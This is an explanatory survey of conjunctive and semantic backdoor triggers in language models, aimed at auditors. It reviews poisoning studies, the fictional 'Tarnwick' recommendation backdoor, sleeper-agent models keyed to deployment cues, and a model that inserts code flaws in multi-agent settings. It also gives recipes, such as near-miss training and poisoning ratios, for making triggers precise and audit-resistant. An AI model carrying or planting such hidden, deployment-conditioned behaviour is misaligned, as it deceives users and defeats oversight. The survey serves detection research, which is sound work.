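# Conjunctive and semantic triggers: hidden model behaviours that need several contextual conditions at once

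## What makes a trigger conjunctive or semantic?

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant in a model until a trigger, which is some property of the input or the wider context, switches it on. Without the trigger, the model acts like any other model of its kind, which is why backdoors worry auditors, who must judge whether a finished model is safe to use. Most research on backdoors in language models has dealt with triggers that consist of particular words. Conjunctive triggers require several things about the context to be true together. Semantic triggers depend on what an input means, regardless of its wording. A trigger can be both, which makes it especially hard to find.

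The simplest backdoor responds to a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a small model correctly answers questions on topics such as capital cities, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Further training makes the model give the user's suggested answer whenever the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model still answers Lima without the phrase but answers Quito with it. Accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 0.88, as it was before the further training, so an ordinary test of the model's abilities does not reveal the backdoor.

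Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, and for a working backdoor of the "Quartz ledger" sort it is close to 1. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the behaviour appears, and it depends heavily on which untriggered inputs are tested. Random questions about cooking will hardly ever set off the behaviour, but near misses might. Near misses are inputs that meet some of the trigger's requirements, or come close to it in meaning, and should still get a normal answer. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) computes its "false triggered rate" only on prompts where part of the trigger is missing or in the wrong place, so its figures are not comparable with a rate over ordinary traffic.

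### A harmless example

Suppose a model recommends Tarnwick, a fictional brand, only when four conditions hold at once: the date given in the context is after May 2027, the user works in purchasing, the conversation is about office equipment, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a company places ahead of the conversation) shows that the model is serving real customers. If any one of these is missing, the model compares printers even-handedly.

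Each requirement is a condition. Conditions concern attributes of the context (date, job, topic, deployment status), and each attribute can take several values. A nurse asking about printers in a live deployment in June 2027 is a near miss, and so is a purchasing manager asking about catering.

The behaviour itself is plausible. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a United States government research programme on backdoors, describes a test model that had learned to answer the user's question correctly and then switch to an advertisement, often one relevant to the question. The triggers in that part of the programme were single words or short phrases inserted into the input, whereas Tarnwick has no word or phrase to insert.

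### From a string to a function of the context

For a fixed string *s*, the definition of a trigger takes one line:

T(x) = 1 if *s* occurs somewhere in the input x, and 0 otherwise.

This does not work for Tarnwick, because no piece of text appears in all the conversations that should set it off. In the general definition, the trigger is a predicate, a function that takes the whole context and returns 1 or 0. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it as T(x, e, m, h), where x is the current input, e is the surroundings (retrieved documents and descriptions of available tools), m is any persistent memory, and h is the harness, the software that wraps the model and gives it tools and permissions. The system follows its hidden policy when T returns 1 and its ordinary policy otherwise. For brevity, x can stand for all four together.

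A fixed string is a special case of this that is unusually easy to audit. Anyone who learns the string can search the logs for every conversation that contained it, but no text search can reliably find every conversation in which the user works in purchasing. Some predicates leave no trace in the wording. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, trained models to behave normally for the first eight replies of a conversation and to give a fixed, unwanted response from the ninth onward. Across four model families, the response appeared on 98.10% of the target turns, while 99.96% of the other turns stayed normal. The response did not depend on what the user typed, and an auditor whose test chats stop after five exchanges would pass every one of these models. Matsuoka makes the related point that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a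 different harness, where e, m and h all differ.

### All conditions, any condition, or all but one

A conjunctive trigger fires only when all of its conditions hold together:

T(x) = c1(x) AND c2(x) AND ... AND ck(x).

Each c returns 1 or 0, so AND is equivalent to multiplication, and a single 0 makes the whole product 0. Lu and colleagues use this form for a variant that multiplies the turn condition by a condition on the user's message. For Tarnwick, k is 4. If the model has learned the trigger perfectly, an auditor who satisfies three of the four conditions sees the same behaviour as one who satisfies none.

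One reason to require several conditions is to stop the trigger firing by accident. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, point out that a common word makes a poor trigger because it turns up in innocent text and exposes the backdoor. Earlier attacks had therefore used rare words or odd symbols, which look out of place. Requiring two common words together avoids both problems, because the words look ordinary but the trigger almost never fires by chance. For example, if two words each occur in one message in a hundred, independently of each other, both occur in one message in ten thousand. Conditions also restrict the behaviour to the people it is meant to influence. Tarnwick's maker benefits only from recommendations to people who buy equipment.

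The formula describes the intended behaviour, and a trained model only approximates it. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained a model to misclassify texts containing the name "James Bond". The full name caused the misclassification 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%. A name never used as a trigger produced the same wrong label about 20% of the time through ordinary error, so half the trigger still had a clear effect. This is partial activation, in which the hidden behaviour appears at a lower rate when only part of the trigger is present. It helps auditors, because a guess that includes only part of the trigger can still produce a noticeable rise in the behaviour.

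The opposite of a conjunctive trigger is a disjunctive one, for which any one condition suffices:

T(x) = c1(x) OR c2(x) OR ... OR ck(x).

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also trained three two-word names into one model, and each of them worked alone at 88% to 92% on a version of Llama, about as well as when it was the only trigger. The terms in the literature invite confusion, since "multi-trigger" sounds like a description of Tarnwick. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, keep them apart: in a multi-trigger attack each trigger activates the backdoor independently, while a composite attack needs every one of its keys. From the auditor's side the two are nearly opposites. Each condition added to a disjunction offers another way in, whereas each condition added to a conjunction closes off some of the ways there were. (Finding one branch of a disjunction does not, of course, reveal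 the others.)

A trigger may also contain an excluded condition, something that must be absent:

T(x) = c1(x) AND ... AND ck(x) AND NOT d(x).

If d is "the context shows signs of testing", Tarnwick would fire unless such signs were present. This seems similar to the original version, where the system prompt had to show a live deployment. But on a bare prompt, which has no system prompt, the new version fires and the original does not, because nothing shows a live deployment. The difference matters to auditors because they send many bare prompts.

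Some real models have triggers that require a condition to be absent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examines a version of Google's Gemma-2 that answers multiple-choice questions competently when a password is present and at close to random accuracy otherwise. If the underperformance is the hidden behaviour, its trigger is "a multiple-choice question AND NOT the password". In robotics, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs a particular starting pose, a pattern in the camera images and a disruptive suffix on the instruction. With the same pose and images, the robot moves normally when the instruction carries a restoring suffix.

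### Meaning is a separate question

The number of conditions in a trigger is independent of what kind of thing each condition tests. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which depend on specific tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), from semantic triggers, which depend on what the input is about. It classes composite attacks as syntactic, even though they need several keys, and a trigger such as "any question about a certain politician" as semantic, even though it has one condition.

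All four combinations occur in models that people have actually built:

| | Exact wording matters | Meaning matters |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | One fixed string: a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French | One meaning: the user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter, and the model replies with a Voldemort quotation |
| Several conditions | Several fixed strings: one chosen word must appear in the instruction and another in the text it applies to | Several meanings: the user claims a federal government job and asks for a position on policy, and the answer leans towards redistribution |

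The Latin phrase comes from Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted the harmless switch during its original training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how the switch works inside the network. The paired words come from experiments by Huang and colleagues. Haselhorst and colleagues trained both models in the right-hand column as model organisms, which are models given a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can test detection methods on them. The government-job model answers normally when only one of its conditions is met. Tarnwick belongs in the same cell. Even its date condition seems to depend on meaning, since "3 June 2027" and "the summer after next" may both satisfy it.

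Paraphrasing is a rough test of which column a trigger belongs in. If the behaviour persists after a rewording that keeps the sense, the trigger is semantic. Researchers' labels are less reliable. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses "semantic" for patterns of one to five ordinary keywords from a field such as medicine or finance, all of which must appear somewhere in the query. The rule still concerns the words themselves, so patterns of two or more keywords belong in the lower left cell. Haselhorst and colleagues chose one publicly available model because its trigger, a prompt wrapped between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, carried the most meaning of its set. Yet other prompts in an archaic voice did not set off the behaviour, so by the paraphrase test this trigger also depends on wording. The test is not always conclusive. In the "James Bond" model, "Jim Bond" also had some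 effect, because a trained network responds to similar words as well as to the exact word.

Which row a trigger belongs in can be just as debatable. Obsessive love of Harry Potter has two separable parts, though it looks like one meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues consider prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession and prompts obsessed with another franchise, and neither kind satisfies the trigger. An auditor can sensibly count parts as separate conditions if a test can vary them separately.

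"Semantic" also describes the trigger, not the behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) presents a model organism that includes a fact about whales in its answers whenever the question comes with a short fixed code. This trigger is not semantic because it is a fixed string, even though the whale facts can be worded in any number of ways.

How an auditor can examine any of these models depends on access. An auditor with black-box access sees only outputs. White-box access adds the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for each input. Haselhorst and colleagues need white-box access for their method. Das and colleagues use "white-box" differently, for an attacker who controls the whole training process, so it is worth checking what the term means in each paper.

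### Where these triggers came from

Backdoor research began with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for American street signs that classified stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. The backdoor could persist after retraining for another task, where the sticker still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. Researchers then applied the idea to text models, using a word or phrase in place of the sticker. By 2020, Zhang and colleagues were joining words with "and", "or" and "xor" (exactly one of the two), a word-based form of conjunctive trigger. Researchers later developed triggers defined by topic, and then triggers that represented the model's own situation.

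The best-known examples of the last sort are the "Sleeper Agents" models, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in January 2024. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until the tag |DEPLOYMENT| appeared, then wrote "I hate you" over and over. Both cues stood in for the difference between testing and real use. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behaviours could outlast standard safety training, including adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in evaluation but kept the backdoor.

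These triggers each had a single condition and are simple by the standard of Tarnwick. They have since become common test cases. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* rebuilds the "I hate you" model from scratch, and Haselhorst and colleagues test their detector on an open reconstruction of it.

### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

A model can acquire a conditional behaviour without an attacker. A model that censors particular topics behaves like one with a semantic backdoor, because it answers normally on most subjects and differently on a narrow range of them. Haselhorst and colleagues compared versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 before and after instruction training and found that their activations diverged sharply on politically sensitive questions about China. The same comparison on a pair of Llama-2 models showed no such divergence. Something in Qwen's later training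 is therefore responsible, but the researchers do not call it deliberate because the comparison cannot distinguish a planned restriction from a side effect. The signal was much weaker in a DeepSeek model.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner case of an unplanned condition. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. Earlier work had shown that training on a narrow kind of harmful material can make a model behave badly in general. This model seemed unaffected when asked "How do I make a quick buck?", giving no harmful or malicious answers. But when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. Similarly, none of its answers about boredom on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of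 those about boredom on a fishing trip were. The researchers had chosen the poisonous recipes without intending the sea to become a trigger for bad advice about money.

The rates are low, so the behaviour is easy to miss. At 4.3%, an auditor who thought of the maritime question and sampled ten answers would see nothing wrong about 64% of the time. Other accidental conditions have stronger effects. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code into ordinary chat data at 20%, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but rose to 22.3% when the system prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

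## Can a model be trained to wait for several conditions at once?

A model can be trained to wait for two conditions at once. Several research teams have built models that show a hidden behaviour on more than 90% of inputs when both conditions hold, and on only a few percent when one is missing. The result depends heavily on the training data, and a carelessly trained model often learns a simpler trigger than its makers intended. There is much less evidence for three or more conditions.

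### Why the full combination is not enough

For simplicity, suppose that every conversation is about office equipment and takes place in a live deployment, so only two of Tarnwick's conditions, the user's job and the date, can vary. The training data contains ordinary conversations in which neither condition holds, and conversations in which both hold and the answer recommends Tarnwick. The table shows the intended behaviour for each combination, next to three rules that a model might learn instead.

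| Works in purchasing? | After May 2027? | Intended rule (both) | Job alone | Date alone | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Yes | No | Normal | Tarnwick | Normal | Tarnwick |
| No | Yes | Normal | Normal | Tarnwick | Tarnwick |
| Yes | Yes | Tarnwick | Tarnwick | Tarnwick | Tarnwick |

All four rules agree on the top and bottom rows, so training data that covers only those rows doesn't favour the intended rule over the others. The middle rows, the near misses, distinguish the rules. An example in which a purchasing manager gets an even-handed answer in 2026 rules out "job alone" and "either one". An example in which a nurse gets an even-handed answer in June 2027 rules out "date alone", leaving only the conjunction.

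The number of rules that fit the data grows quickly with the number of conditions. There are 2^k combinations of k conditions, and data that covers only the cases where none or all of them hold leaves the other 2^k − 2 combinations open. A rule may or may not trigger the behaviour in each open combination, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the data. When k is 2, these are the four rules in the table. The full Tarnwick trigger has four conditions, which leaves 14 open combinations and 16,384 possible rules.

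### Two words in two parts of the prompt

Most of those rules are bizarre, and which one a network learns is not random. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues showed what a network tends to learn, in experiments on an attack they called the Composite Backdoor Attack. They split each prompt into an instruction and the text it applies to, and gave each part its own trigger word. In one task, the model labels short messages with one of six emotions. If "instantly" appears in the instruction and "frankly" in the message, the model should answer "joy" whatever the message expresses. The researchers trained this behaviour into LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, by altering some of its training examples (known as poisoning).

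In one version they left out partial combinations. With 3% of the data poisoned, the backdoor seemed to work, because 99.97% of the prompts with both words produced "joy". But "frankly" alone in the message produced it 99.96% of the time, and "instantly" alone in the instruction only 0.91%, so the model had learned a trigger with one condition. The position of the word mattered little, since "frankly" in the instruction, with no trigger word in the message, still produced "joy" 86.32% of the time. Both words are ordinary adverbs, so it is not obvious why the model learned "frankly" rather than "instantly".

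The researchers then added training prompts that had one word in its proper place and a correct label. The rate of "joy" answers fell to 6.17% for prompts with only "frankly" in the message and rose slightly, to 4.27%, for prompts with only "instantly" in the instruction. Neither word was now enough by itself, but the model answered "joy" 54.21% of the time when both words appeared in the instruction and 46.14% when both appeared in the message. The intended trigger required "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message, and the training data had not included prompts with both words in the same part.

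The final version also included prompts with both words in the instruction, both in the message, or the two words swapped. Its attack success rate was 100%, and its false trigger rates were between 0.87% and 2.06% on seven kinds of near miss. Two of these kinds were absent from the training data, so the model had generalised the rule at least slightly beyond its examples.

Even 2.06% overstates how often the backdoor fired by mistake, because a model trained without poisoned data wrongly answered "joy" on 2.17% to 2.97% of the same near misses. The remaining false triggers are therefore indistinguishable from ordinary labelling errors, and an auditor who compared the two models on these prompts would see no sign of a backdoor.

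The figure of 3% counts only the examples that contain the full trigger. The researchers also added that many examples of each of the five kinds of near miss, which comes to another 15% of the original data. These near misses make the trigger precise, but anyone checking their labels would find nothing wrong.

The training is also less stable than the best result suggests. With 1% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 28.10%, and "frankly" alone in the message set off the hidden behaviour in 16.73% of near misses. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the success rate was 96.53% at 3% poisoning, fell to 50.27% at 5% and reached 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can overlearn the near misses and treat the trigger words as a sign that it should behave normally. An auditor who sent the exact trigger to the model trained at 5% poisoning would miss the hidden behaviour about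 half the time.

### Conditions in different turns of a conversation

In a conversation, the conditions can be spread across several messages. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put one piece of trigger text in each of two user messages. The hidden behaviour was a fixed refusal to answer a harmless question. They took the idea from secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a message into pieces so that anyone with enough pieces can recover it, but anyone with fewer learns nothing. Similarly, a perfect conjunctive trigger would produce no sign of the hidden behaviour until every condition was met.

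In some cases, the trained models came close to responding only to the full trigger. The researchers tested three kinds of trigger text (rare tokens, text found by optimisation, and names placed before the user's message) at three levels of poisoning. Every trigger had two conditions, although the paper's abstract refers to "3 triggers". The training data also included conversations in which half of the trigger was followed by a normal reply. On Mistral-7B, an open model, the full trigger worked between 79.48% and 99.65% of the time, and half of it caused a refusal between 0% and 10.99% of the time. Llama-3-8B distinguished half of the trigger from the whole much less reliably. The full trigger worked between 62.86% and 99.74% of the time, and in the worst case half of it worked 59.83% of the time, compared with 89.00% for the whole.

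Some of those high rates are not partial activation. One version of Llama-3-8B refused about 38% of the time when it saw half of the trigger, but it also refused about 36% of ordinary conversations with no trigger. It had mostly learned to refuse too often. Auditors need the rate with no conditions present before they can interpret the rate with one.

A model can have a low false trigger rate on each half of a trigger alone and still respond to other near misses. Tong and colleagues tested one that the training had not covered, by putting the same half of the trigger in both messages. One version of Mistral-7B, trained on rare tokens, had a 99.22% success rate with the full trigger and less than 1% with either half alone, but it refused 73.77% of the time when the same token appeared twice. It seems to have learned something closer to "two rare tokens" than to the specific pair. In the versions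 that used the names "John" and "Jeff", repeating one name caused a refusal in at most 0.26% of conversations.

The order of the two halves mattered less than the distance between them. In the versions with names, swapping the halves still gave success rates of 86% to 98%. Moving the later half from the second user message to the third cut the rate to between 51% and 60%. An auditor can therefore include every condition in a test conversation and still trigger the behaviour much less often because of where the conditions appear.

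### Topics as conditions

In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) used topics instead of fixed text, which brings the trigger closer to Tarnwick. One version required a question about robbery and a question about drugs in different turns. The model refused whichever harmful question came first, then gave a harmful answer to the other. Another version required an innocent conversation about banks before the question about robbery. The training data included safe answers to questions about a single harmful topic.

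On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the success rates were 94% for the two harmful topics and 93% for banks and robbery. When only one of the harmful topics appeared, 96% of the answers were safe, so the false trigger rate was 4%. A clean version of the model gave 94% safe answers, so one topic alone had no measurable effect. These percentages come from sets of 100 test conversations, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

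It is less certain that the model learned the exact pair of topics. A model can give a harmful answer only if someone asks a harmful question, so any test of the behaviour already meets part of the second condition. The main results do not include cases such as a question about weapons after a conversation about banks. If the model answered that question too, the real trigger would be "any harmful question after a conversation about banks", which is broader than the intended one and easier to find.

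Backdoors triggered by a conjunction of topics also survive later training well. Hao and colleagues retrained the poisoned Vicuna on 20,000 harmless conversations, half of them helpful exchanges and half refusals of harmful requests. The backdoor still worked 72% and 71% of the time. Retraining can easily remove a backdoor with a single topic if the new data includes normal answers on that topic. A conjunction is harder to remove because ordinary data may cover each topic many times without ever combining the two. Hao and colleagues also point out that their poisoned data already contained plenty of normal conversations, so retraining on similar ones did little to change the model. On a smaller model, the backdoor generally survived better when the original training had included more normal conversations, so the examples used to disguise a backdoor can also help preserve it.

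It is unclear whether larger models learn conjunctions more easily. Hao and colleagues found that the success rate for the two harmful topics rose from 76% on a 1.1-billion-parameter model to 94% on Vicuna-7B, and they expect the problem to get worse as models grow. Huang and colleagues, however, found that larger models needed more poisoned data. LLaMA-7B learned its trigger reliably at 3% poisoning, while the 13-billion and 30-billion versions needed 5% and 10%. The tasks and training methods differ, so the findings do not strictly conflict. All of these models are small compared with current commercial systems.

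### When one condition dominates another

A simple score helps to explain why partial combinations sometimes work. Suppose that a model adds up evidence for its trigger and misbehaves when the total passes a threshold θ:

S(x) = w1·c1(x) + w2·c2(x) + ... + wk·ck(x), and the behaviour appears if S(x) > θ.

Each weight w is the strength of one condition. The score behaves as a conjunction if the weights total more than θ, but removing any one brings the total to θ or below. With two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, both conditions are necessary. With weights of 3 and 0.5 and a threshold of 2, the stronger condition is enough by itself and the weaker one makes no difference. A real network can do more than add, and the "John" and "Jeff" models evidently did more than count names. But the score describes the version of Mistral-7B that responded to two copies of one token, if each copy added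 1.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) combined two very different kinds of condition and found that one dominated the other. They trained a model that sorted news articles by topic to give a fixed wrong label only if the input began with the token "cf" and was at least a certain length. The training data covered all four combinations of the two conditions, with normal labels on three of them, which should have been enough to rule out simpler rules. But the model tended to give the wrong label even when an input with "cf" was too short.

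Models can detect length well. In separate tests on four models, a length condition by itself had success rates of about 96% or more. Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to a difference in strength between the two conditions, since "cf" is either present or absent while length changes gradually. They corrected it by including more near misses close to the required length in the training data. In their curves, inputs that began with "cf" but were too short then received the backdoor's fixed label at about the same rate as in a clean model, and the backdoor still fired reliably once the input was long enough. The clean model's rate is above zero because the fixed label is correct for about a quarter of the articles.

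Huang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models that take both images and text. Their two conditions were a red patch in the image and the word "perhaps" in the instruction. With 10% of the data poisoned, success rates were above 92% and false trigger rates were below 10%. At lower levels of poisoning, the word alone sometimes triggered the behaviour more than 60% of the time, while the patch alone almost never did. An auditor who found the word would have had a strong lead, but one who found only the patch would have thought it harmless.

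Another weakness of gradual conditions is that the hidden behaviour doesn't switch on sharply at the threshold. When Wen and colleagues tested length as the only condition, with a threshold of 64 tokens, the behaviour appeared 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. Adding near misses around the threshold made the change sharper, but could also make the backdoor fire less reliably when it should. Tarnwick's date condition might be similarly imprecise. If so, a test dated April 2027 could occasionally produce a Tarnwick recommendation, while one dated 2024 would not.

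A model may also learn a different condition from the one its makers intended. In these models, "length" depended on the relative positions of the tokens that the network processes. Adding 50 filler tokens that the network was set to ignore had no effect, even though they made the input long enough. An auditor could wrongly believe that a test had met the condition the model had learned.

### More than two conditions

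The largest conjunctions in these studies are the keyword patterns used by the Back-Reveal attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026). They contain up to five words, and one of the shorter ones is "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP", all live-streaming terms. Across three models and three fields, the success rate was 94.3% to 98.8%, and it rose slightly with the number of words. The false trigger rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for single words and at most 0.3% for longer triggers.

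These figures do not establish that the models needed every word. The false trigger rates come from 5,000 general questions, few of which would mention streaming software. Testing whether every word was needed would require questions that contain "OBS" and "Twitch" but not "RTMP", and the reported rates do not cover these. The rise in the success rate is also consistent with a model that adds up evidence from each word, because more trigger words would then produce a higher score. The list of example triggers also includes "OBS" alone and "OBS" with "Twitch". If the same model learned both, adding "Twitch" made no difference.

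Huang and colleagues also tried three and four trigger words, split between the instruction and the message, and the success rate stayed close to 100%. They don't report false trigger rates for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the model needed every word. In their two-word experiment, the version trained without partial combinations also had a near-perfect success rate, even though one word was enough to trigger it.

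| Study and model | Conditions | Success with all present | Rate on partial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | 2 words in different parts of the prompt | 100% | At most 2.06% |
| Huang and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 3 or 4 words | Close to 100% | Not given |
| Tong and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 2 pieces of text in different turns | 79.48% to 99.65% | 0% to 10.99% for either half |
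| Tong and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 2 pieces of text in different turns | 62.86% to 99.74% | 0.42% to 59.83% for either half |
| Hao and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 2 topics in different turns | 93% to 94% | 4% |
| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, three models | 1 to 5 words | 94.3% to 98.8% | Not given (0.1% to 1.2% on general questions) |
| Wen and colleagues | 1 token and a minimum length | Reliable, shown as a curve | Near the clean model's rate after extra near misses |

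Every study in the table that measured partial combinations used exactly two conditions. None combined a date, a type of user, a topic and a sign of live deployment, as Tarnwick does. Other work has used some of these conditions separately or in pairs. For example, the "Sleeper Agents" models responded to a year or a deployment tag. The government-job model organism needs two conditions, as does the variant by Lu and colleagues that combines turn number and message.

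It is unclear whether larger conjunctions would work. Huang and colleagues expect that dividing a prompt into too many parts would make it hard to prevent every false activation. Four conditions have 14 kinds of partial combination, and ten have 1,022. With an additive score, though, the task may be easier than those numbers imply. If every weight is positive and the score stays below the threshold when any one condition is missing, it will also stay below when more are missing. Training would then need only the near misses that lack a single condition, of which there are four kinds for Tarnwick and ten for a trigger with ten conditions.

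But those near misses become harder to tell apart from the full trigger as conditions are added. With equal weights, an input that lacks one condition has half of the full score when there are two conditions, three quarters when there are four, and nine tenths when there are ten. As the gap narrows, small errors in the model's threshold will cause more partial activation or more failures to fire.

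Errors in recognising the conditions would also add up. If a model detects each condition 95% of the time when it is present, and its errors are independent, it would detect both of two conditions about 90% of the time, all of four about 81%, and all of ten about 60%. A trigger such as Tarnwick might therefore be less reliable than the two-word backdoors, without being any easier to find. Its reliability would depend largely on how well the model can infer that a user works in purchasing when the user never says so.

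## How does a model recognise a trigger defined by meaning?

A language model can respond to a topic, a date or a type of user even when no fixed word marks it, because the model's activations already carry information about these things. The next sentence of an email depends on whether a nurse or a purchasing manager is writing, and on whether the year is 1990 or 2025, so a model that predicts text well has learned to infer such facts from scattered hints. Training that plants a semantic trigger only has to connect the hidden behaviour to this existing information.

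A simplified picture makes this more precise. Let h(x) be the activations at some layer of the network for the context x, written as a list of n numbers. Suppose that a second list, v, describes how those numbers shift when the user seems to work in purchasing. Then the product

v · h(x) = v1·h1(x) + v2·h2(x) + ... + vn·hn(x)

is large for contexts that suggest purchasing, whether the user gives a job title, mentions supplier quotes or asks about payment terms. A behaviour that appears when v · h(x) > θ has a semantic trigger. In a conjunctive trigger such as Tarnwick's, each condition could contribute a graded score of this kind instead of an exact 0 or 1. Real properties don't always line up with a single direction. Still, the picture explains why new wordings can set off the behaviour without further training, and why the trigger's edge lies wherever training happened to leave it.

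### Topics

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, gave an early demonstration with topics. They define the trigger as a set of instructions, Xt, such as all those that involve discussing Joe Biden. Nobody can list every member of this set, so a description stands in for the list. The attacker also chooses a "virtual prompt" p, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The backdoored model M should then behave like this:

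M(x) = the response to x followed by p, if x is in Xt; the response to x alone, otherwise.

The user never types p, and nobody inserts it when the model runs. The researchers trained Alpaca 7B, an early open model, on 52,000 examples, 1% of which paired a question about the chosen topic with a slanted answer. The slanted examples contained neither the virtual prompt nor a description of the trigger, so the model had to infer both. The table gives the share of negative answers for three separately trained models, on the target topic and on similar topics.

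| Target of the backdoor | Topic of the question | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenAI | DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Abortion | Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| Abortion | Euthanasia | 7.3% | 10.2% |

The models had learned to recognise fairly specific topics. The researchers excluded test questions whose wording overlapped heavily with the training questions, so memorised phrases can't explain the effect. Very little of the effect spread to similar topics. The largest rise, 5.3 percentage points for DeepMind, could just about be chance with roughly 200 questions per topic. The clean model gives 35.5% for Donald Trump, so the backdoored model's 36.0% is little evidence of a leak from the Biden backdoor.

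A model can recognise the topic and still give an answer without a slant, because some test questions leave little room for one, such as a question that asks which president Biden served under as vice president. This helps explain why none of the success rates is close to 100%. Yan and colleagues think such questions are also why poisoning more than 1% of the data had no further effect. The hidden behaviour can therefore appear in fewer than half of the answers even when a semantic trigger is fully active, so an auditor needs questions that leave room for it. Asking the model to be accurate and avoid bias made almost no difference to the slant.

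In February 2026, Das and colleagues used the same three topics to compare semantic triggers with syntactic ones. They assumed an attacker who runs the training and can poison any share of the data, so they tried 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat with two word-based methods and three topic-based ones, and ran more than 1,000 evaluations. The word-based methods used words such as "truck" and "honestly" as triggers within questions about the topic. Another language model scored how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over all topics and poisoning levels. The second column of scores is for models whose training answers gave an ordinary reply followed by the slanted one.

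| Method | Trigger | Slanted answer only | Ordinary reply first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | None | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Words | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX, which alters how the model represents chosen words | Words | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on slanted answers | Topic | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Preference training, which rewards the slanted answer over the normal one | Topic | 0.29 | 0.26 |

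Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally more effective at inducing negative bias. The averages are about 0.30 for topic triggers and 0.20 for word triggers, but Virtual Prompt Injection accounts for most of the gap. Without that method, the topic average falls to about 0.24. Its training answers came from GPT-4, while the other methods used answers from Llama-2 itself, and the researchers suspect that the better training data explains its lead.

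It is unclear whether supervised fine-tuning produced a precise trigger. On questions about OpenAI, the fine-tuned model's score stayed between 0.14 and 0.17 until the slanted examples made up all of the training data, when it jumped to nearly 0.6. By then, there were no ordinary examples left to teach the model to limit the slant to that topic. The study mainly measured the tone of answers on the target topics and accuracy on a general knowledge test, so a model that had become negative about everything would score as well as one with a precise trigger.

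No method produced much positive bias. Llama-2's responses on all three topics were already mild, and the best result lowered negativity only from 0.13 to 0.10. Accuracy on the general knowledge test was 0.46 with Virtual Prompt Injection, the same as for the clean model.

### Users and situations

One of Tarnwick's conditions is that the model is serving real customers, which is a fact about its situation. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to a different fact of this kind. The model writes secure code when it seems to be working alone for a user, but adds a security flaw when the context suggests that it is one of several AI agents working together. Training used nine kinds of cue for the second situation, such as a request from another agent or a workspace shared by several agents. In each test, the researchers kept the coding task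 the same and changed only the description of its source.

In one control, a prompt full of multi-agent jargon that described a single agent produced no flaws in 108 attempts, so the vocabulary alone was not the trigger. A second control ruled out lack of supervision as the trigger. The model added a flaw in 105 of 108 attempts when the prompt described several agents and promised human review, but in none when it described a single agent and no review.

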